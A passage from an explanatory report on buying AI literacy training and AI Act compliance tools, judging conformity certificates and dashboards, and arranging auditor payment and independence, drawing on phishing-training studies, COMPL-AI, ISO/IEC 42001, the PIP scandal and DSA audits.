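| Checks carefully | 5 of 6 | 2 of 14 | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Overrules everything | 6 of 6 | 14 of 14 | 6 of 20 (30%) |

With a pass mark of 70%, the recruiter who never checks would pass, so the retailer should set separate minimums for the first two columns. Verí recommends the same principle for AI agents, which can act as well as answer, so a high knowledge score shouldn't make up for giving an agent permission to change files during a read-only task. Verí found no validated test of a person's ability to supervise such agents across the whole job, from limiting permissions to checking that the work was done. The proposed assessment, which has separate layers for knowledge, checking, reliance and a realistic task, is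 itself untested.

Six bad recommendations are too few to grade one person reliably. Someone who catches half of them on average has an 11% chance of catching at least five of the six. The results are more useful for the whole team, because they can show which kinds of mistake most people miss.

### Whether compulsory training changes behaviour

No large field study appears to have tested whether AI literacy courses change how employees use AI. The closest comparison is training against phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving up a password. Companies make staff take this training every year, vendors sell it ready-made, and researchers can measure how staff respond by sending them fake phishing emails.

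Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital group, through eight months of fake phishing emails in 2023. All employees had to complete an annual online security course with videos and quizzes. The researchers found no significant link between how recently people had completed the course and whether they clicked. This is the result closest to an AI literacy certificate, but the study had no group that had never taken the course, so it would miss a benefit that lasted for years. Earlier studies suggest that the benefits of such training fade within months.

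The hospital also ran a randomised trial of a second kind of training, which appeared on screen when someone clicked a link in a fake email. Four groups of roughly 3,950 people each got a different version, and a fifth group saw only an error page. The trained groups' click rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower. The choice of email mattered far more, with the share of recipients who fell for it ranging from 1.8% for the least convincing email to 30.8% for the most convincing, a supposed change to the vacation policy.

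More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people formally completed fewer than 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish training may be more careful to begin with.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of one company. Showing employees training on screen after they clicked on a phishing email didn't make them more resilient and could even make them more susceptible. Warnings attached to suspicious emails worked well, and so did letting employees report them. This suggests that a reminder inside the retailer's screening tool, shown when a recruiter is about to reject someone, might do more than a yearly course.

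Some training has worked. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2017 field experiment by Jensen and colleagues. Ten days after training, people taught to pause and think about an email were less likely to give up their university passwords than people taught rules or given no training. Ho and colleagues also cite many laboratory studies with positive results, though these usually tested people soon after training.

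AI training could do better than phishing training. Phishing emails are rare and designed to deceive, while a recruiter uses the screening tool every day and may not know basic facts about it, such as what a score means. One good explanation could therefore change many decisions. Still, the hospital's results are a reason to expect little from a generic, mandatory course that people click through.

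### The case for buying a certificate anyway

A ready-made course gives a company a dated training record for very little money. This is useful now that Article 4 requires companies to take measures on AI literacy but not to guarantee any particular level of it. The amendment has brought completion certificates closer to what the law requires, but they are still just as weak as evidence of skill.

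A common course also gives colleagues a shared vocabulary and basic knowledge. If a recruiter and a manager both know that a screening tool can misjudge a whole group of applicants, they can at least discuss the problem. For staff who only use a chatbot to draft advertisements, the risk may justify no more than two hours of training on its typical errors.

Small firms have the strongest case for outside training, because a shop with five employees is unlikely to have anyone who could design it. But they needn't pay for it. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends several providers of free courses, including AI Campus, which published *EU AI Act* (2026), a news item on the amendment. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, repeats the Commission's advice in *Useful resources*, which points small firms to 251 European Digital Innovation Hubs, 80% of which offer AI services, including training. A paid certificate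 mainly buys convenience, or a document for a client who insists on one.

### Steps for a buyer

1. List who uses which AI system, and for what decision. The Bundesnetzagentur's guidance starts here too.
2. For each job, write down the mistakes that would hurt somebody. For the retailer's recruiters, these might be rejecting everyone below a cut-off unread, or trusting a score for a job the tool knows little about.
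3. Use a free course for the basics, and spend the budget on training that uses your own tool and your own past cases. Recruiters will need this anyway when the AI Act's rules on overseeing high-risk systems start to apply.
4. Ask a seller how many people fail, how many retakes they get, and whether anyone has compared test scores with performance at work. Ask which sentence of Article 4 the certificate is supposed to satisfy.
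5. Test staff on realistic cases before the training. Then train a randomly chosen half and test everybody again, with new cases. With 40 recruiters, this can detect a large improvement, though not one of 1.7 points. Train the other half afterwards if it worked.
6. Repeat the test a few months later. If people still miss the same bad recommendations, change the tool or the procedure, for example by making recruiters read a sample of rejected applications.
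7. Record what the training covered, how long it took, who attended and why you chose it. Keep the test results with a note of what you did about them, so that a poor score is followed by evidence of a response.

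## Buying and judging conformity tools and certificates

Training records cover the retailer's own staff, but the vendor is mainly responsible for the screening software under the EU AI Act. The Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, so its provider must carry out a conformity assessment before selling it in the EU. The rules behind that assessment don't apply to hiring tools until 2 December 2027, and most of the technical standards for them are unfinished, but sellers already offer scores, badges and certificates that are supposed to show compliance.

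### Who assesses a high-risk system

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set seven requirements for high-risk systems. They cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy together with robustness and cybersecurity. The provider also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products.

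Who checks all this depends on the kind of system. The table is based on the European Commission's web page *Article 43*, which reproduces the rule, and on the changes the European Union made in July 2026.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Original start date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and most other listed uses | The provider alone | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
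| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider alone if it has fully applied the official standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The retailer's vendor will therefore assess itself. *Annex VI*, reprinted by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, sets out a short procedure. The vendor checks that its quality management system complies with the Act. It then examines its technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements, and checks that its design process and its plans for monitoring the tool match that documentation. Finally, it signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking found on toys and electrical goods in Europe, and registers the tool in an EU database.

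The self-assessment procedure involves no outsider and includes no test of its own. Any evidence of accuracy must already be in the documentation, which the Act requires to include test results and signed test reports. Lawmakers limited outside assessment at first partly because professional certifiers' experience was mostly in product safety. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to hiring tools, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

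Until then, no notified body can certify an ordinary CV-screening tool under the Act. If a seller offers the retailer such a certificate, it has no basis in the law. The July amendments added a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess. Apart from regulated products, the list covers only remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition.

### Two lawful ways to avoid the assessment

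An EU provider may decide that its tool poses no significant risk even though its use is on the high-risk list, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. New York employers make a similar decision about whether their software is covered, but the EU provider has to leave more evidence. It must write down its reasoning, register the system and give the reasoning to national authorities if they ask. Systems that profile people can't use this exemption, so most tools that score applicants don't qualify.

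The other way is to launch before the high-risk rules start, because they cover a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amending regulation's recitals, the provider need only have lawfully sold one unit of the same type and model before that date. A vendor that launches its tool in November 2027 and leaves the design alone may never have to assess it, so the vendor has a reason to launch early and put off improvements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but the retailer is a private company.

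An older tool can lawfully be sold without a declaration of conformity, so a retailer that licenses a tool in 2028 should ask whether the vendor has assessed it at all.

### Standards that arrive late

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the Commission requests from the European standards bodies and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. Providers don't have to follow it, but one that does gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

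According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write the standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The EU gave the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. They gave six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts and let a draft skip the final vote if the consultation on it (the enquiry) went well. In that case, any comments from the enquiry are held for the next version, so the first edition could contain faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

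By late October 2026 one harmonised standard was in place under the EU AI Act, EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it covers the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI, and Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says it took legal effect on 14 October. The standard gives a vendor the presumption of conformity only for its procedures, so a vendor could follow it perfectly and still sell a tool that recommends the wrong applicants.

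The other standards are at various stages. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the risk-management standard was still a draft out for enquiry in May. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, a government site, lists 18 published standards and 35 under development from the committee responsible. The 18 include technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, so a published document doesn't necessarily have any effect under the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act before deciding whether to cite it. A seller whose tool follows a draft is guessing at what the final standard will require, and its customers get no presumption of conformity.

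The standards will largely decide what counts as compliance, so it also matters who writes them. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies work. A complainant had earlier questioned the Commission about the transparency rules at CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on the AI committee. Companies that sell AI or help with compliance would gain from a standard they can meet easily.

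### What the products examine

| Product | What someone examines | Effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard with a percentage score | Whether the customer has filled in fields or uploaded files | None |
| "AI Act ready" badge | Whatever the seller decides | None |
| Document generator | Nothing, since it drafts text from the customer's answers | The documents count if they are complete and true |
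| COMPL-AI benchmark suite | A language model's answers to sets of test questions | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A sample of an organisation's procedures for managing AI | No presumption of conformity |
| EN 18286, applied in full | The provider's quality management system | Presumption for that system only |
| Notified body's certificate | Procedures and technical documentation | Required for some biometric systems and products |

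The Act does not recognise "ready" badges. The official mark is the CE marking, which on a hiring tool will mean that the provider assessed its own work. EU law also forbids marks likely to mislead people about what the CE marking means, so a badge that imitates it could be illegal. Before December 2027, a seller can honestly use a "ready" badge if it links to a list of what the seller checked. Without that list, the badge gives a buyer no evidence that the seller checked anything.

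Document generators save typing, but the provider is still responsible for what the documents claim and can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for giving authorities incorrect information. A generator that describes testing that never happened therefore leaves the provider worse off.

The EU also plans free alternatives to these products. Under the July amendments, the Commission must create a simplified documentation form for small and medium-sized providers, and notified bodies must accept it. The EU's AI Office must also develop a questionnaire, with an automated tool, for organisations that have to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights. These are mostly public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. A retailer that uses AI only to screen job applicants normally doesn't have to do this assessment,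 so it has little reason to buy a module for it.

A buyer should also check which version of the AI Act a product uses. The Commission's page on Article 43 carries a notice that its text predates the Digital Omnibus amendments. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks additions to the Act in green and deletions in red, so a buyer can compare it with a dashboard's checklist in a few minutes.

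### How an unfinished standard becomes a percentage

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate but doesn't specify a number. A finished standard would presumably explain how to choose a measure of accuracy and test for it. Until there is one, the designer of a compliance tool has to turn the requirement into something the software can check.

An easy item would be "Have you documented your accuracy measures?" A harder one would be "Does the tool pick the applicants whom experienced recruiters would pick, for this job and at this cut-off?" The seller has good commercial reasons to choose the easy question, because it suits every customer, takes no effort to verify, and lets the score rise during the trial period. A customer who answers the harder question may have to collect data for months and may not like the result.

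Even a careful mapping can produce very different scores. Adrian Saxton's *AI Adoption Controls Framework*, one person's website, splits the AI Act into 31 items. It counts 17 as directly met by the framework's controls and 13 as partly met, and treats one as deliberately out of scope. A seller could turn those figures into several percentages:

- 55%, if only direct matches count
- 76%, if partial matches count as half
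- 97%, if any match counts

Saxton gives the plain counts and rates confidence in the mapping, which is more honest than giving a single percentage. Saxton drafted the mapping with AI assistance and checked it on 10 November 2026, but the entry for Article 4 still describes the duty as making sure staff are "sufficiently AI literate", wording the EU had replaced in July. If a conscientious author can miss the change, some commercial dashboards have probably missed it too.

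### A dashboard at 90%

Suppose the retailer's vendor uses a dashboard with 50 document fields spread across the seven requirements, and has filled in 45. The other five are empty because nobody has tested the tool. They all concern accuracy: the measure chosen, the test data, the result, the result for different groups of applicants, and the signed test report.

The vendor's salesperson tells the retailer that the tool is "90% compliant". The table shows the scores that other ways of counting would give, and how the vendor could raise the tool's score.

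| What the vendor counts or does | Score |
|---|---|
| Counts filled fields | 45 of 50, or 90% |
| Counts requirements with every field filled | 6 of 7, or 86% |
| Counts requirements that someone has tested on the running tool | 0 of 7, or 0% |
| Adds 50 easy fields, such as names and version numbers, and fills them | 95 of 100, or 95% |
| Types "we monitor accuracy regularly" and similar sentences in the five empty fields | 50 of 50, or 100% |
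| Runs the test, finds that the tool agrees with experienced recruiters 55% of the time, and enters that | 50 of 50, or 100% |

The last two rows are the most worrying. A vendor that writes vague sentences gets the same score as one that runs a proper test, and a terrible result counts as much as a good one. If the recruiters would have advanced half the applicants, a coin toss would agree with them about 50% of the time. A tool that agrees 55% of the time is therefore nearly useless, but the dashboard would show it as finished.

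The Act also requires a high-risk system to meet every requirement that applies to it, so a system that meets six and fails the seventh doesn't comply, whatever its average score. The New York tool with a self-rated coverage of 67% had the same problem.

A better dashboard would show each requirement separately, mark it as unproven until someone attaches evidence, and record whether the evidence was good or bad. Sellers could easily build this. But most of a customer's requirements would stay "unproven" for months, and a rival whose dashboard showed a rising percentage would probably win the sale.

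### COMPL-AI

COMPL-AI is a more serious attempt at measurement. Researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released this open-source set of benchmarks for large language models in October 2024. They translated six principles in the AI Act, such as transparency and technical robustness, into 18 technical requirements and matched these to existing benchmarks. They then ran the suite on 12 models and gave scores between 0 and 1.

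Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had the highest average, 0.89. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.46 on avoiding discriminatory output, and a model from Alibaba scored 0.37. Companies have since replaced all these models, but the results show why a buyer should look at separate scores, since a model can do well on average and badly on the measure that matters most for hiring.

The suite has advantages over a dashboard of document fields because it tests behaviour, anyone can rerun it, and a poor result lowers the score. The researchers also reported that benchmarks were weak or missing for some requirements, and presented this as a finding about the state of testing. A company selling only a score would have less reason to do so.

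A COMPL-AI score can't show that the retailer's tool complies. The suite tests a general model, while the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 apply to a finished high-risk system. The vendor may have added instructions, training data and a cut-off score, any of which could make the tool better or worse at judging applicants than the underlying model. The researchers used their own interpretation to match benchmarks to legal articles. The Commission welcomed the suite as a first step when they released it, but that gave it no legal force.

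Because the benchmark questions are public, a developer can also train a model on similar ones until its score improves. LatticeFlow sells AI assessments, so it gains when companies treat such scores as a measure of compliance. These points don't make the results wrong, but they are reasons for the retailer to ask for tests on applications like its own, which the vendor can't have prepared for.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

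ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, such as assessing a system's impact on people and assigning responsibility for it. An organisation that wants the certificate decides which controls apply and explains its choices in a statement of applicability. An auditor from a certification body then checks a sample of the procedures. A certificate usually lasts three years, with smaller annual audits in between.

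Vendors and companies that only use AI can get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It can show that a vendor has people and procedures for handling problems, which many small vendors lack. But ISO/IEC 42001 isn't a harmonised standard, so certification brings no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. EN 18286 was written for the Act's quality-management requirement, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 lets organisations set many of their own objectives. Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, a German consultancy's post about the new German edition, compares the two as evidence under the Act. A vendor with the ISO certificate can reuse much of the paperwork for EN 18286, but it can't substitute one for the other.

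The certificate's scope matters as much as its name. A certificate for "customer support operations in Dublin" doesn't cover the team that trains the screening model. The retailer should also ask for the statement of applicability, because it shows which controls the vendor left out.

### Who checks the certifier

Anyone can set up a company and sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. To accredit one of these companies, a national accreditation body, such as the Dutch Accreditation Council or UKAS in Britain, examines whether it is competent, impartial and consistent. The accreditation body's assessors read the company's files and watch some of its auditors at work.

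Certifiers of any management system must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1 to be accredited. That standard bars them from selling management-system consultancy, which is stricter than New York's rule for bias auditors. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifying AI management systems, including what auditors need to know about AI and how much time they should spend on an audit. Without a rule on time, certifiers could compete by offering shorter and cheaper audits.

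Accreditation doesn't involve a second audit of the vendor, and neither the accreditor nor the certifier has to test whether the screening tool picks good applicants. The vendor still chooses and pays the certifier. A buyer can at least check that the certificate carries an accreditation body's mark and that the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001, since a certifier accredited for information security may not be accredited for AI.

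### accessiBe and the automated fix

The best-documented case about an automated compliance tool involves accessWidget, software that accessiBe sold to companies to make their websites easier for people with disabilities to use. accessiBe advertised that the widget could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the usual technical standard for accessibility.

In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, alleged that accessiBe had falsely claimed its widget could make any website compliant with accessibility guidelines. The FTC said the widget had failed to make basic parts of some websites compliant, including menus, headings, tables and images. It also alleged that accessiBe had presented paid articles and reviews as independent opinions. The company settled for $1 million. The order became final in April 2025 and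 bars accessiBe from claiming that its automated products can make any website compliant unless it has evidence.

Web accessibility shows why such claims are tempting. Software can easily count the images on a page that have a text description, but it is much worse at judging whether a description would help a blind customer. A seller that presents this count as compliance is doing the same thing as a seller whose dashboard counts document fields.

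The FTC acted under advertising law, and the case doesn't establish how European authorities would treat an "AI Act compliant" badge, but it does show that a compliance claim can itself be unlawful. The retailer can use this in negotiations by asking the seller to include its website's compliance claim in the contract. A seller that advertises compliance but disclaims it in the small print gives the buyer reason to doubt the claim.

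### PIP and what a notified body must do

The breast-implant scandal at the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows the limits of stronger assurance. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland, which assessed PIP's quality system, visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never examined its business records or ordered tests of the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told investigators that he had staff hide the truth from the inspectors. By the time French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013.

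Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law at the time did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps needed to meet their obligations. The court left compensation to national law. Germany's highest civil court then dismissed Schmitt's claim, while a French appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

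PIP was committing fraud, so the failure can't be blamed only on a lazy inspector. An inspector who checks documents will rarely catch a client who falsifies them. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation therefore requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. The AI Act requires periodic audits and lets notified bodies run extra tests, but it doesn't require unannounced visits.

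Hiring tools won't get even that. If the vendor's documents describe a test the vendor never ran, the retailer has to rely on a national authority asking for the files, a whistleblower, or its own tests to find out.

### The accusations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer on Substack, who claimed to have worked for a former customer, accused the American start-up Delve of selling fake compliance. Delve's software helps companies prepare for audits under security and privacy standards. The writer alleged that Delve gave customers invented evidence and referred them to auditors who approved reports without really checking them.

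TechCrunch, a technology news site, reported the accusations and Delve's denial. Delve said that independent licensed auditors, not Delve, issue the compliance reports, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It also said that what the writer called pre-filled evidence was templates like those other platforms offer.

An anonymous accusation and a denial don't settle what happened. But both sides described a platform that prepares the evidence and can also introduce the auditor, and that arrangement creates a risk at any company that uses it. An auditor that gets most of its clients from one platform has a reason not to reject that platform's files. The retailer can ask any vendor with a new certificate who introduced the auditor and how many of the auditor's clients come from the same source.

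Some use of templates is reasonable, because most small companies have much the same password policy and would waste effort by each writing its own. A template becomes a problem when it records an event, such as a meeting, a test or a review, that never took place. The buyer can check for this by picking three dated events in the vendor's documents and asking who was there.

### Why the tools can still be worth buying

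There is a good case for the cheaper tools, mostly because they save time on paperwork. Suppose a small vendor needs three hours to write each of the 50 fields, at €80 an hour, for a total of €12,000. A tool that halves the time saves €6,000, so a €2,500 subscription pays for itself in the first year. The figures are invented, but the result holds over a wide range, because at these prices the tool pays for itself if it saves more than about 31 hours of work.

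Better records are also useful in themselves. Providers must keep the documentation of a high-risk system available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Staff leave and files disappear in that time, so software that stores each version with a date and an author makes it much easier to find out who decided on a cut-off and why.

The strongest argument for the dashboard is that, even at 90%, it correctly showed five empty fields, all about accuracy. A vendor that sees this in December 2026 has a year to fix it. It could collect 500 past applications, have recruiters judge them without seeing the tool's scores, and repeat the test after making changes. A vendor that found the gap in November 2027 would have to delay its assessment or fill in the fields without test results. The list of missing items is the useful part of such a product, and the percentage at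 the top draws attention away from it.

A buyer should therefore ask the vendor for the list instead of the score. For each empty field, the vendor should say whether text or a test is missing, because text can be written in an afternoon and a test may take months. The retailer can then try the tool on some of its own past applications, starting with the 20 cases it prepared for its recruiters. Twenty cases are too few to measure the tool's accuracy precisely, but if it gets half of them wrong, the retailer should not buy it, even if it is certified.

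## Arranging payment and checks so that auditors can report bad results

The retailer can test a hiring tool on its own past applications before buying it, but an applicant or a regulator has to rely on an audit somebody else arranged. A city, a legislature or a buyer large enough to dictate terms to vendors could change that arrangement, and other regimes have tried most of the options.

The closest comparison is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. In the US, Congress rewrote the rules for companies' financial auditors in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. In September 2026, California enacted *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), under which the state will designate private "independent verification organisations" to assess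 AI systems.

| | New York bias audits | DSA audits | US company accounts | California's SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Employer or vendor | Platform | Committee of independent directors | AI company, if it wants an audit |
| Who pays | Employer or vendor | Platform | Company | AI company |
| Limits on other services | Work on the tool itself, and financial interests | Related services, for 12 months before and after | Eight named kinds of service | Criteria due by January 2028 |
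| Who gets the full report | Client | Client, regulators and, with redactions, the public | Public gets the opinion, inspectors can see the working papers | The law doesn't specify |
| Who rechecks | Nobody routinely | The Commission, if it chooses | A dedicated inspector | Nobody routinely |

### Who chooses the auditor

The DSA's first two audit rounds include one suspicious change of auditor. In the first round, published at the end of 2024, EY, Deloitte and KPMG produced 17 of the 19 reports. The social network X hired FTI Consulting, the only auditor to give negative conclusions on whether a platform had met its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to fundamental rights.

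Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*, reports that X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and hired BDO for the second round of audits. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties for which the European Commission was investigating X. Albert takes this as a sign that a platform can replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one.

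X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, and one case can't prove much. Two of the 19 platforms, X and AliExpress, switched. If two had been picked at random, X would have had about an 11% chance of being one of them.

Sarbanes-Oxley moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. This costs little and helps when managers want to mislead shareholders, but directors also want to avoid discrimination suits, so they may be no more eager than managers for a frank bias audit. A regulator could instead assign auditors at random, as in the Gujarat experiment.

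Random assignment needs enough auditors. Only 11 firms produced the published New York reports, and some couldn't audit a given employer because they sell it software or advice. The agency that keeps the list of auditors could also come under pressure to leave strict firms off it. As a compromise, the city could draw three names and let the employer reject one. The employer could still avoid the strictest of the three, but it couldn't search the whole market for the most lenient.

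Another option is to limit how long an auditor can stay. Cen and Alur note that the DSA bars the same auditor from serving more than ten years in a row. Sarbanes-Oxley requires a new lead partner every five years but lets the firm stay, so the firm still wants the contract renewed. Congress also had its audit office study whether to require companies to change audit firms, and the office concluded in 2003 that this might not be the most efficient reform. Large audit firms estimated that a new auditor's first year would cost over 20% more. They had an interest in a high estimate, and 20% of a $1,950 bias audit is only $390.

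### Who pays

SB 813 lets an AI company pay its verifier at market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. The DSA has a similar ban. These rules cost almost nothing and stop a client from withholding the fee over a bad report, but the client can still hire a different auditor the next year.

A central fund would go further. Suppose 1,000 New York employers each paid $5,000 a year into a fund run by the city, which then paid auditors a flat $4,000 per audit. The remaining $1 million would pay for 100 rechecks at $10,000 each. Employers would pay much more than the cheapest audits cost today, so more of them would probably argue that the law doesn't cover them. But the city would gain a list of the employers that accept that they are covered. Auditors might do careless work if the city set the flat fee too low. There is also a risk that a future mayor would spend the fund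 on something else.

Auditors can depend on the companies they audit for access as well as money. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, and a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. A public fund could have bought the credits, but OpenAI would still have controlled access to its internal records.

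### What else the auditor may sell

In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Sarbanes-Oxley later barred auditors from selling eight kinds of service to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuation and the design of financial systems. The company's audit committee must approve most other services in advance.

Accounting researchers disagree about how much advisory fees affect audits. In 2002, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson linked higher fees for non-audit services to more earnings manipulation. The same year, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no sign that such fees made auditors less willing to warn that a client might fail.

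The case for a ban on advice is stronger when auditors would be judging their own work. Under California's companion law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells audits of AI controls that state law requires must register with the state from January 2029. A registered auditor can't assess anything it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client, or assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant job with the client in the previous 12 months. These terms could stop an auditor that fixed a vendor's low ratios from later certifying the results, though a firm that had only given advice could argue that it hadn't designed anything.

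The law is weaker than the draft. According to California Legislature documents from 2025, the draft would also have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the client. The final text only bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the client still has a reason to be lenient. BABL AI, a bias-audit firm, supported the bill. Its founder testified for it and also attended the hearing on behalf of an association of algorithmic auditors. Established auditors may welcome a barrier to cheaper rivals, but strict terms would also apply to them.

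A broad ban on other services could drive auditors out of the market, because many depend on income from software or training. Registration fees could do the same. An estimate for the 2025 draft put the cost to the state at $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees from 100 auditors had to cover that, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which would leave only large firms. Licensed accountants could benefit further, because they can meet the independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

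### Who decides what to measure

An auditor that can't be fired may still produce a useless report if the client writes the criteria. Holznagel (2025) read most of the first-round audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* and found that EY, which audited Facebook, had agreed in its contract with Meta not to give opinions on what the law means. Meta was responsible for defining unclear terms. Facebook took its duty to act on users' complaints without undue delay to mean acting within 72 hours. It set the threshold for suspending users who "frequently" post illegal content at seven infringements in a year, and the suspension was a 24-hour block.

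Publishing these definitions was useful because regulators can now dispute them. But EY tested whether Facebook met its own standards, and Holznagel found no instance in which EY said a definition was inadequate. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give any opinion on the design or operation of platforms' algorithms. Auditors can set their own benchmarks, as FTI did in its audit of X when it used published readability tests to judge whether X's terms were clear.

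A regulator can remove the client's discretion by setting the criteria itself, as New York did with the impact ratio, but it may choose bad ones, like the median test. An easier safeguard is to make the auditor file a plan before it sees any results, stating which records, groups and cut-offs it will use. This takes a few hours and stops the auditor from choosing a method because of its result. The client can still lobby for a favourable plan, so the regulator would need to read some of the plans.

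In Britain, standards for assurers are still at an early stage. The law firm Wiggin (2025) says the government put off certifying assurance firms because it considered the market too young. A consortium chaired by BCS started work in June 2026. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), it has a year to write a voluntary ethics code, define the necessary skills and map the information that assurers need from clients. The last task could help auditors when vendors refuse to give them records. But techUK and BCS could both gain from rules that are easy to meet, because techUK, a trade association, leads the industry group that speaks for companies building and buying AI, and BCS already sells professional certificates.

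The White House's accord with frontier AI developers has a timing problem, because the deadline for hiring auditors comes a month before the deadline for internal control standards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, gives the dates agreed in December. Each company will hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027.

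The companies will therefore hire auditors before finishing the standards. An auditor hired early could help improve the standards, but it would then be judging its own work. The auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies only aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January.

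### Who sees the full report

Under the DSA, a platform must send its audit to the regulators and publish it, whatever the result. It can remove confidential information only from the public version. Because of this duty, FTI's report on X is still public although X changed auditors, and anyone can compare it with the new auditor's report. A New York employer, by contrast, can keep a bad audit private.

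Auditors paid by platforms have reported failures under these rules. Gjorgjiev (2026) found negative conclusions in every first-round report except Wikipedia's, and in reports on 19 of the 23 services audited in the second round. A Commission official called the first round largely a success and said many companies were already correcting themselves (Bertuzzi, 2024). This is fairly good evidence that client-paid auditors will report bad results when the client can't hide them. However, the negative findings mostly concerned narrower duties, and only X got one for its handling of systemic risk.

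A legislature could make publication less risky by offering a safe harbour to employers that publish on time and fix what the audit found, though too much protection would remove the reason to fix anything. Trade secrets are easier to protect, because the regulator can receive the full report while the public gets a version with redactions marked. A table of impact ratios would reveal little even if a city agency leaked it.

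Independent researchers can look for problems that nobody asked the auditor to examine, as they did when pymetrics supplied data without a veto over the findings. Article 40 of the DSA gives approved researchers a legal way to get platforms' data. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and make their results public free of charge. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets, but can't refuse outright. Extending this access to hiring vendors' data, as Bommasani and colleagues suggested, would require the regulator to have staff who can vet researchers and protect applicants' records.

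### Who rechecks a sample

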